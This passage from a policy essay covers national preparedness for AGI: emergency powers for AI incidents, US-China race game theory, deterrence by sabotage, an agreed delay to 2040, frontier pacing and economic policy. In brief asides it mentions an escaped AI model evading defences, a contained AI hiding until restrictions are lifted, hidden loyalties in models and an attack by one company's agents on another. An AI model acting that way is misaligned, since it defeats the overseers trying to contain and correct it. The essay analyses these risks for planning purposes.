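By the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Two days after his statement, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of further attacks, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). The advice was reasonable, but the government was still working out its own plan for such emergencies.

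Britain could catch up fairly cheaply. In 2026 it assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities, and the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for testing policies against possible AI futures, which Aldane describes in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has the job of connecting the assessment to the scenarios. The scenarios describe what the world might be like in 2030 but don't list what the government would need to be able to do then, and the risk register treats AI as a long-running problem instead of a possible emergency. Naming an official to connect the assessment to the scenarios would cost almost nothing.

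### Incidents too fast for a plan

Unlike a flood, which usually gives some warning, an escaped AI model might try to evade the defences against it and do its damage before officials had worked out whom to call. The Cabinet Office, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), concedes that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread wider than the ones governments are set up to handle. Gruetzemacher accepts that some incidents could move too fast for humans to make decisions at all. A 24-hour reporting deadline would be of little use in those cases.

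Officials can make some decisions in advance. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast. A government could likewise authorise cloud companies to suspend an account as soon as certain warning signs appeared, since a mistaken suspension would be easy to reverse. Automatic rules work less well as the stakes rise. Gruetzemacher thinks they are generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm could cut off the electricity to hospitals.

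Irreversible events are a bigger problem for the planners. Gruetzemacher distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". Only precautions taken beforehand could help with the second group, so emergency plans cannot substitute for testing and limiting models. But many severe incidents would leave time to respond. An epidemic that began with AI-assisted research would spread over weeks, and a government that had rehearsed its response would save lives throughout.

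An incident can also develop too slowly to trigger an emergency plan. Gomez and colleagues found that rules built around single events miss harm that accumulates, such as psychological damage among a chatbot's users, because the emergency has no clear start date. They suggest copying banks, which track fraud losses and act when they exceed a set limit. The same approach might work for a country gradually handing AI more decisions than it could take back, if there were a way to measure this.

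### Powers that outlast the emergency

People who distrust emergency planning for AI expect some emergency powers to outlast the emergency, as they did in France. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ended it almost two years later, once parliament had written several of the powers into ordinary law. The critics' case is stronger for AI than for floods, because the end of an AI emergency would be harder to recognise. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI system might hide until officials lifted the restrictions. The surest way to prevent its return would be to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely. A government that wanted to keep control of the country's networks could therefore justify doing so by saying that the danger might remain, because nobody could disprove it.

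The capability ratings partly account for this. On the externalities scale, the worst score goes to measures whose harm lasts for years after the government withdraws them, or falls on people who were in little danger. A government can also choose a rule that admits only measures whose sole downside is the money and effort they take. However, Mengesha and colleagues tell raters to imagine a government acting in good faith, which is an odd assumption for scenarios about the concentration of power, where the government itself may be seizing power. Planners could rate each power a second time, assuming that the worst plausible leader holds it.

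Much of the planning, such as contact lists, exercises, a lead agency and reviews after incidents, needs no new powers and threatens nobody's liberty. The objection applies mainly to the power to cut things off, which the pilot suggests can be decisive when few other measures are. Declining to prepare that power would not reliably keep it from ministers, because a frightened parliament can pass a sweeping law overnight. A law written in calmer times can specify what officials may shut down, for how long, and who must vote on an extension. For AI, it should also specify what evidence would show that the emergency was over, and leave that judgement to someone other than the ministers who hold the powers.

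## Preparing while rival states compete: resilience, deterrence or agreed delay

An emergency plan can help a country through an AI accident, but it helps much less against a rival government that rushes to build AGI, or one that attacks to stop others from building it first. Security strategists start with these dangers, and they write mostly about the United States and China.

Proposals for resilience, deterrence and agreed delay share a premise that a government which believes the first state to build AGI will gain a permanent advantage has a reason to hurry, even at the expense of safety, and its rivals have a reason to stop it. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, warned that the temptation to start a pre-emptive war may grow as more governments come to see AGI this way. He also mentioned sabotage of training runs, raids by special forces and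 the assassination of leading researchers. All this could happen even if the advantage turned out to be small, because governments act on what they expect.

### The race as a game

RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) analyzes the problem using the prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment that RAND researchers developed in the 1950s. In the version below, which uses invented numbers, the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

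| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| The US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same goes for China, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A losing state, which gets 0, would also have reason to wreck its rival's data centres if it expected to end up with even 0.5 after retaliation.

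Much depends on the 5. With a prize that large, inspections alone would achieve nothing, because the United States would do better to race even if it were certain that China was holding back. Suppose instead that a lead were worth only 2, perhaps because the other side could soon catch up. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States can now expect:

- from racing: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*
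- from holding back: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

Holding back is better when *p* is above one half, so the United States' ability to check what China is doing now matters a great deal. If the United States also made itself less vulnerable, so that losing was worth 0.5 instead of 0, holding back would be better whenever *p* was above one third.

Danger to both sides also changes the payoffs. If two hurried projects would probably both lose control of their systems, "both race" might be worth −5 to each state, and a state would rather let its rival win than race too. If racing alone were also risky enough to reduce its payoff from 5 to below 3, holding back would be best whatever the rival did. Root (2026) analysed more elaborate games of this kind for RAND in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and found that shared risks, such as misuse and misalignment,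 could create conditions for cooperation.

No government can assign reliable numbers to these outcomes, and the real race has more than two competitors. But the strategies below differ mainly in which numbers they are meant to change.

### Winning the race

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known proposal for winning the race to AGI. Its 2024 report called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The commission wanted Congress to support AI, cloud and data-centre companies with multiyear contracts and funding, and it wanted the Pentagon to give the effort its highest priority for supplies.

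The case for this is strongest if China will race whatever the United States does, because American restraint would then gain nothing. A government project could also do things that companies can't. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that RAND researchers have found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights. A rival that stole them would have the model without having to develop it. A single project would also have no domestic competitor to beat. If it were a year ahead of China, it could spend some of that year on safety, whereas a company a few weeks ahead of another company has almost no time to spare.

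The original Manhattan Project was secret, and Germany was not close to a bomb. A modern one would need enormous data centres, which satellites can photograph, so China would see the attempt and have time to race harder or sabotage the project. The proposal also assumes the winner can control what it has built. Beall shares the commission's concern about China and wants the United States to out-compete it militarily and commercially. But he thinks the race to AGI itself "cannot be won with China—only survived", because nobody yet knows how to steer such systems reliably. He would keep nationalisation in reserve and seek a treaty.

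A supporter could answer that a government project can include ways to halt its own work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests what a centralised AGI project would need, without taking a position on whether to centralise development. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the training of each new model. Engineers would have to report certain model abilities well before those abilities reached the level at which development must stop, and both engineers and leaders could call an emergency pause. Another team would prepare for military threats, theft of the model weights and attempts by insiders to seize power.

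These are good rules, but they would be difficult to follow in the very situation the project exists for. A board told that China is three months behind will find it very hard to order a six-month halt. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds. It would have to use its advantage without violence, leave rivals their sovereignty and avoid provoking retaliation, which she concedes may be impossible. If so, the project should put diplomacy first.

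### Riding it out

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, an April paper for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course that takes, and on leaving its leaders as many options as possible once advanced AI exists. They reject the idea that the country must either win the race or slow it down, and they think an all-out race is itself a serious danger to national security.

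Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities as these change. They draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Missile submarines are a familiar example. Once both superpowers had submarines that could survive a surprise attack, neither had much to gain by striking first. By analogy, a country that kept spare transformers, spread its data centres across several power grids and stored copies of important models securely would lose less to an attack. It could also react more calmly to news of a rival's breakthrough.

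The great attraction of this strategy is that it does not require a date for AGI, a correct reading of Chinese intentions or an agreement with anyone. Much of the work would also help in an ordinary cyberattack. Beall notes that the defenders of power grids, banks and communications have always planned for threats that move at human speed. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, goes further and argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge, because the less resilient country suffers more from each accident.

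The resilience strategy is weakest if the first-mover advantage is as large as racers believe. A country can prepare for better drones or faster hackers, but it may have no defense against a weapon that only a superintelligent system could design. Supporters can reasonably reply that the leading state would still have to build factories, test weapons and decide to use them. Resilience gives its rivals longer to catch up, though nobody knows how much longer.

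Resilience to a rival's progress also does not protect a country from AI developed in its own laboratories. If an American model escaped, spare electrical transformers would help with the damage, but the strategy does not try to limit how fast companies build such models. It works better alongside the testing and emergency powers in the previous sections than as a complete plan.

### Deterrence by sabotage

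Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the best-known deterrence strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, so every state should expect such a bid to fail. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

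A rival would escalate its response in steps, beginning by spying on the project. It might next interfere covertly with a training run to make the model worse without its developers knowing why. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power supply or cooling with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. The threat reduces the 5 in the payoff table, because a state that raced alone would lose its data centres before it could benefit from its lead.

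Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in this position, because a data centre is a large, fixed and fragile target. Their advice is mostly about keeping the position stable. Governments should tell each other which steps they might take, so that nobody mistakes sabotage of a training run for the start of a general war. They should also build the largest AI data centres far from cities and find ways to let rivals confirm that a data centre is doing harmless work. The broader strategy includes keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists, and making more chips at home. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI because it assumes that China would do nothing in response.

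This is a serious argument, and it requires less trust than any treaty. Its main difficulty is knowing when to act. Everybody can recognise a nuclear explosion, but there is no particular day on which a training run becomes a bid for domination. Beall points out that AGI needs only computing power, electricity and expertise, and leaves no radiological traces like those of a uranium plant. A better algorithm might make an old data centre far more dangerous without changing its appearance. A rival would strike too late if it waited for certainty, but striking on suspicion might destroy a medical research project and start a war.

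Beall calls talk of bombing data centres irresponsible but says it is taking hold in capitals around the world. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND's AGI project, Mazarr proposes that states rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

Defenders of MAIM can answer that states can attack each other's data centres with or without a written doctrine, and that public rules are safer than improvisation. That is a good reason to set up hotlines and agree on signals, but a weaker one for relying on sabotage as the main safeguard, because a threat that nobody can time well may provoke a rival without deterring it.

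Deterrence also conflicts with resilience. The better a country protects its training clusters, the less it has to fear from sabotage, so a rival could see that protection as preparation for a dash to superintelligence. Protecting hospitals, banks and the power grid raises this problem far less, so a government that wanted both resilience and deterrence could start there.

### Plan A: an agreed delay until 2040

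AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, contains a much more detailed proposal. Its six authors, who include the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, expect AI companies to build systems smarter than people within one to ten years. They think that if the race continues, it will probably end with people losing control of those systems or with a tiny group controlling everyone else. Their alternative, Plan A, is a scenario centred on a deal between governments. They recommend the deal but do not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

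Plan A works roughly as follows:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence. Other countries with major AI programmes, or with an important part of the chip supply chain, eventually join. There is no world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies and lets the others check.
2. The parties declare their AI chips and install monitoring equipment in the data centres that hold them.
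3. The data centres that train frontier models publish their research, including the designs of models, the training methods and the techniques for keeping models under control. Data centres that serve customers stay private.
4. Dozens of companies in different countries use this research to catch up with the leaders, so no company or state has a commanding lead.
5. The parties forbid AI from rapidly improving AI without limit. Progress continues at something closer to its historical pace, and superintelligence arrives around 2040.
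6. Each side keeps the ability to destroy the other's new computing power if the deal collapses, for instance through remote kill switches, or because the newest computers stand where the rival can reach them.

The third step is the most unusual, because companies and governments normally treat such research as their most valuable secret. Publishing it would let outside scientists look for dangerous methods and for hidden loyalties in models, meaning behaviour that secretly serves whoever trained them. It would also make an agreement easier to enforce, because inspectors would know what a normal training run looks like.

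The sixth step, "mutually assured compute destruction", is a form of deterrence. It resembles MAIM, but with two large differences: the states agree to the threat in advance, and they aim it at machines that both have declared. If China broke the deal, it would lose the new computers that were supposed to give it the lead, and so would the United States. This would directly lower the 5 in the payoff table. But a false alarm or a hacked kill switch could destroy a large part of both countries' AI industries in an afternoon, so the plan would need excellent safeguards.

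The date depends partly on how long anyone can keep track of chips. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), an outside summary, says the plan has about ten years before states could build large amounts of untraceable computing power. That period, counted from the 2029 deal, ends at about the time superintelligence is due. According to the same summary, AI improves quickly in the early 2030s, then pauses mid-decade at the level of a human genius so that researchers can work on keeping more capable systems safe. Companies then put millions of genius-level systems to work before anyone goes further.

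**Could a state cheat?** Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised the plan for the Effective Altruism Forum, report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project that relied on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. Rodriguez and Cox also consider a case in which China hides a data centre under a hydroelectric dam, and conclude that the attempt would probably fail.

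Their conclusion is plausible while the open projects continue, but less so during the planned stop. A state that secretly controlled the entire undeclared 1% would have about a hundredth of the declared computing power, but it could still read the published research. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate Negele and colleagues reported, about four years of improvement would make up for a hundredfold shortage of chips. Algorithms might improve more slowly under the deal, and the secret project would still need good engineers and a lot of electricity. Even so, the parties could not safely stop for long while publishing all their research.

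Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring may reveal that a state has broken a rule, but can't give that state a reason to stay in the agreement as leaders, technology and the balance of power change. The parties would also still have to trust the initial declarations of chip numbers, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes, although the system's designers hope to remove the need for trust. They would also have to believe that inspectors were not spying. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not yet exist.

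The threat to destroy computing power partly answers Friedman, because it gives each state a continuing reason to comply. The authors would also ask critics to compare Plan A with the other plans, few of which are as detailed. That is fair, but for all its detail, Plan A still depends on an unlikely event near the beginning, the signing of a deal in 2029. If the monitoring technology takes one to two years to develop, as the outside summary reports, governments would have to start on it by 2027 or 2028 to have it ready in time.

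*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter treaty and includes the full text of an example, which would forbid superintelligence until people can develop it safely. The treaty would need much the same inspections as Plan A. The paper accepts that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but it considers a continued race more dangerous.

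### What each strategy has to assume

The four strategies depend on different beliefs about rivals, and a government might reject one because it disagrees with a single cell in this table.

| | Detection | Rivals' intentions | First-mover advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project-style programme | Rivals will see the project but fail to stop it | They will race whatever the US does | Large and lasting |
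| AGI Rideout | Some moves may go unnoticed, so a country must be able to absorb a surprise | Uncertain, and possibly aggressive | Small enough for preparation to offset |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Spies will recognise a bid for dominance in time | States would rather stay level than risk losing their data centres | Large enough to make sabotage worthwhile |
| Plan A | Inspectors can track nearly all computing power for about a decade | The US and China fear an uncontrolled race enough to sign and stay | Large, unless cheating also destroys the cheater's new computers |

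Nobody has good evidence about the right-hand column, since no state has ever had AGI. But evidence about detection can be gathered now, because engineers can test monitoring devices and intelligence analysts can practise on existing data centres. The Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI, which must assess how far adversaries are pursuing AGI, could contribute to this work.

Work on verification is also unusual because people with opposed strategies want it. It is central to Plan A. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang need it so that states don't attack harmless data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse would give even a government project to beat China its own verification team, so that leaders could switch to diplomacy if they found AGI too dangerous to build. A few billion dollars for monitoring equipment would be a small price for keeping that option open, and the United States would lose little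 else if China refused to sign anything.

### Slowing down before there is a deal

A treaty could take years, and some developers want to slow down sooner. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They also described the trap shown in the payoff table, in which each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

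Anthropic's Dario Amodei took up their phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a September essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors. The attack by OpenAI's agents on another company had also alarmed him. He thought a swarm with similar faults and greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

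Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have used them to learn how to prevent such behaviour. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Models now misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

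His plan has three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work on its premises with almost the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The White House has made a modest start on the third by moving towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

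In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned this into five principles for a law. The most novel is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly better model, during which it could not use that model to help develop the next one. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

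Anthropic will try a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

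In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay on behalf of the AI Futures Project but estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Gould and Bostock (2026) examined the waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement | Estimate by |
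|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

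A six-week delay can set Anthropic back by only a few days because its research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods until January and then train a better model than they would have trained in November. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new generation of models. Its effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait would provide about four months of delay, well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for.

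These figures are uncertain and not independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI might accelerate, so an error in that model would affect every row. Lifland gives medians from wide ranges and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The estimates also measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its weights and this prevents a foreign intelligence service from stealing them, the delay will have been worthwhile even if the next milestone arrives on almost the same day.

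But if the estimate of two to three days is roughly right, the delay is too short to give people who fear China much reason to object, or people who fear superintelligence much reason to celebrate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is among those who fear superintelligence. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85.

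Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will require many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so a purely domestic slowdown cannot be enough. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while also trying to slow China.

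Amodei responds to the fear of losing to China by arguing that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and supports the three bills Amodei recommends, one of which concerns chip security. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had argued in August, in *How to pace the US frontier*, that slowing frontier development in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones and could steal American algorithms. This is probably true to some extent, but how far it protects the lead depends on how much of China's progress is independent of American work, which won't be properly tested until there is a pause long enough to matter.

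OpenAI, which paused its frontier training in August 2026 (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*), has also endorsed pacing. Its cybersecurity blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, promises "concrete policy proposals for pacing the frontier soon". OpenAI does not appear to have published a blueprint on pacing by early December. The closest document is a shorter statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes and to require safeguards before each increase.

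According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman has explained three proposals that the industry has discussed to employees, and getting every frontier developer to accept the same one would be even harder than pacing a single company. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considers the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI does refer to a possible yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But to turn perplexity into a limit, the companies or their governments would have to decide which score is too good and what a laboratory must do when its model reaches that score.

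## Preparing the economy for AGI

AGI could make millions of people poorer even if it does what its owners ask and no governments fight over it. A firm that can rent an AI accountant for $2 an hour has little reason to pay a person $40. Part of the saving goes to customers as lower prices, and the rest goes to whoever owns the firm, the model and the data centre. An accountant who is replaced can look for another job, but AGI could do most other office jobs too.

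New machines have usually raised wages in the long run. In his Bank of England keynote, *Transformative AI*, Korinek (2026) explained why AGI might be different. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who is also affiliated with the Anthropic Institute, argues that labour was the bottleneck in the industrial age because firms could build more machines but could not produce more workers. AI makes labour reproducible too. Korinek expects some work to remain for people, such as where customers value human contact, but he warns that if labour loses its value, the benefits will go mainly to the owners of capital.

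Governments that want to soften this have to start early, because tax and welfare systems change slowly. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) notes that many US states took months to extend unemployment benefits during the pandemic because their computer systems were old. A new tax can take years to introduce, and by then the people who would pay it may have more money to fight it.

### How a falling labour share shrinks the tax base

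The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive. In a hypothetical country, it falls from 60% to 40% while AI makes the economy a fifth larger. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 120 |
| Wages | 60 | 48 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 72 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 14.4 |
| Tax on capital | 6 | 10.8 |
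| Total revenue | 24 | 25.2 |
| Revenue as a share of income | 24% | 21% |

Workers have lost 12. Replacing half of that would take 6, but government revenue has risen by only 1.2. Had the labour share stayed at 60%, the same growth would have raised revenue by 4.8.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by Korinek and Lockwood, warns of this squeeze, in which the tax base erodes just when redistribution is most needed. But the invented country could still pay the full 6 if it raised the tax on capital to about 22%, and owners would keep 56 after tax, compared with 34 before. The hard part is having the tax in force when wages fall, and collecting it from owners who can move their money abroad.

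Economic growth and labour's share of income can also change independently, so a single forecast is a poor basis for a budget. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) analyse scenarios with different combinations of faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a higher capital share. For each scenario, they assess the effect on federal debt and the possible policy responses.

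### Eleven policies and four criteria

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), a July essay by two economists at Google DeepMind, evaluates eleven policies for managing the disruption. It now appears on the site of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that Google DeepMind launched in September, as Constantin reported. The institute says its pieces are not Google's official view.

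Jacobs and Imas judge policies by four criteria: welfare and resilience, agency and democratic empowerment, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. Durability matters because nobody knows whether AI will displace a few professions or most of them, and agency matters because a person can have enough to live on but no say over where the money comes from.

It is hard to find a policy that does well on all four. The judgements below are illustrative and are not Jacobs and Imas's own ratings. They cover three common proposals: unemployment insurance, investment accounts that the government opens for citizens, and a negative income tax, under which the tax office pays people with low earnings.

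| | Unemployment insurance | Capital accounts | Negative income tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and resilience | Quick help after a job loss, none after a pay cut | Little help for many years | Help whenever earnings are low |
| Agency | Time to look for a suitable job | Shares that people own outright | Payments that a later government could cut |
| Durability | Good in a recession, poor if the jobs never return | Best if capital takes a growing share of income | Works in most scenarios, but the cost could soar |
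| Feasibility | Exists already, on ageing computers | US accounts for newborns exist already | Needs up-to-date earnings records and a lot of revenue |

A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures in scenarios that range from mild disruption to an economy with almost no need for human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy centred on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

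Suppose the tax office pays $15,000 a year to anyone with no earnings and reduces the payment by 40 cents for each dollar earned, so that it reaches zero at earnings of $37,500. If AI cut a translator's pay from $35,000 to $20,000, her payment would rise from $1,000 to $7,000. Her total income would fall by $9,000 instead of $15,000, and no official would have to decide whether AI had caused the loss or whether an emergency had begun.

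This is a strong argument for the policy. But supporting ten million people without earnings would cost $150 billion a year at this rate, and supporting 80 million would cost $1.2 trillion, which a tax on shrinking wages could not cover. The paper also relies on an automated evaluation with multiple AI agents, which is a reasonable way to compare many policies but can't show how real people would respond to them.

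### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) in April and called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Its main proposal is a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also wants higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay. In August it gave grants to 14 projects to test and challenge these ideas, as it announced in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

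Futurism objected that the fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the tech industry, when governments could expand programmes that already work. The objection is fair if the fund replaces those programmes. If AI succeeds and capital takes a larger share of income, the fund pays well when wages are weak. If the AI boom collapses, people could lose their jobs and their dividends at the same time, and they would need ordinary unemployment insurance.

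Anthropic's framework is more detailed. It begins with better statistics, a small government unit to track AI's effects, and new computer systems for paying benefits. After that, the measures depend on unemployment:

- **About 5%.** The government extends capital accounts towards all working-age adults, insures workers against part of a pay cut when they change jobs, and gives tax credits to firms that move staff into new roles instead of dismissing them.
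- **About 10%.** Unemployment benefits last longer, automatically and in every state. People who have used them up receive monthly payments for basic needs.
- **Above historical peaks.** The government replaces income for a large part of the workforce over the long term, and finds new taxes to pay for it.

Anthropic wants the accounts to start early because they take a long time to grow. An account that starts with $5,000 and grows 6% a year would hold about $6,700 after five years and $14,300 after eighteen. If AGI arrived in five years, the money would last most families a month or two. Anthropic concedes that the accounts can't make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

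At 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives that slow the replacement of workers. These measures would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its customers. Work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz offers some support for this. They found that when redistribution is costly, it is efficient to also steer technology towards uses that raise the incomes of the lowest earners. But steering becomes less useful as labour matters less to the economy, so it is a way to gain time in the middle of the transition.

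Anthropic warns that some early measures could do harm later. Wage insurance, for example, helps only people who find another job, so it may strengthen the link between work and income when society needs to loosen it. For the highest tier, the company says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies, but it lists options such as a basic income and taxes on AI use. It has committed $200 million to research on economic policies and $150 million to a fellowship programme for people early in their careers.

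### What to tax, and who should own the capital

If taxes on wages no longer raise enough revenue, Korinek and Lockwood would first tax consumption, because people still spend money when most of their income comes from capital or the state. A consumption tax works less well once autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources, for example to build more data centres, because little of that use counts as human consumption. The government would then have to tax the AI systems themselves.

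Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI to harvesting fish. Taxing AI heavily today leaves a smaller AI economy to tax later, just as overfishing this year leaves fewer fish to breed. The best tax rate therefore depends on how much people value income now over income later.

*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, which the seller would collect. Sellers already count tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, for billing, so the tax should be fairly easy to administer. However, a company that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would make no taxable purchase. A hospital that used AI to read more scans would also pay the same rate as a firm that had dismissed its call-centre staff.

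*Taxing artificial intelligence would be a big mistake* (2026), an opinion column in Gulf Today, argues that governments should help workers adapt to AI and share in its benefits instead of taxing it. The column proposes starting with the removal of occupational licensing rules that make changing jobs needlessly hard. Anthropic also wants to ease those rules. This is good advice as long as there are other jobs to move to, but it offers workers little if AI can do those jobs too.

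Governments also have to choose between giving people money and giving them ownership. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the options by how much control over capital they give citizens. A basic income gives the least, because people can influence the owners only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares. With universal basic capital, citizens hold the shares, collect the dividends and may be able to vote at company meetings.

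People who favour ownership fear that a basic income would not last. Governments and employers have a reason to listen to workers, who can strike, but could ignore people whose labour is worth very little. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour the market does not value highly. They add that people who wanted the security of owning shares could buy them with a basic income. The best reason for the state to hand out shares anyway is that very concentrated ownership could give a few people dangerous political power, which would harm everyone else however they had spent their money.

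Ownership has another advantage for countries without AI companies. Korinek thinks the distribution problem is most severe between countries. If AI replaced call-centre workers in Manila, most of the profit might be made in California, where the Philippines could not tax it. A Philippine fund could own shares in the AI company and receive dividends wherever the company did business, but the government would need the money to buy the shares before they became expensive.

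### Unemployment as a trigger

| | Could start now | Waits for a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Better statistics, capital accounts, wage insurance | Longer benefits at about 10% unemployment; long-term income replacement above historical peaks |
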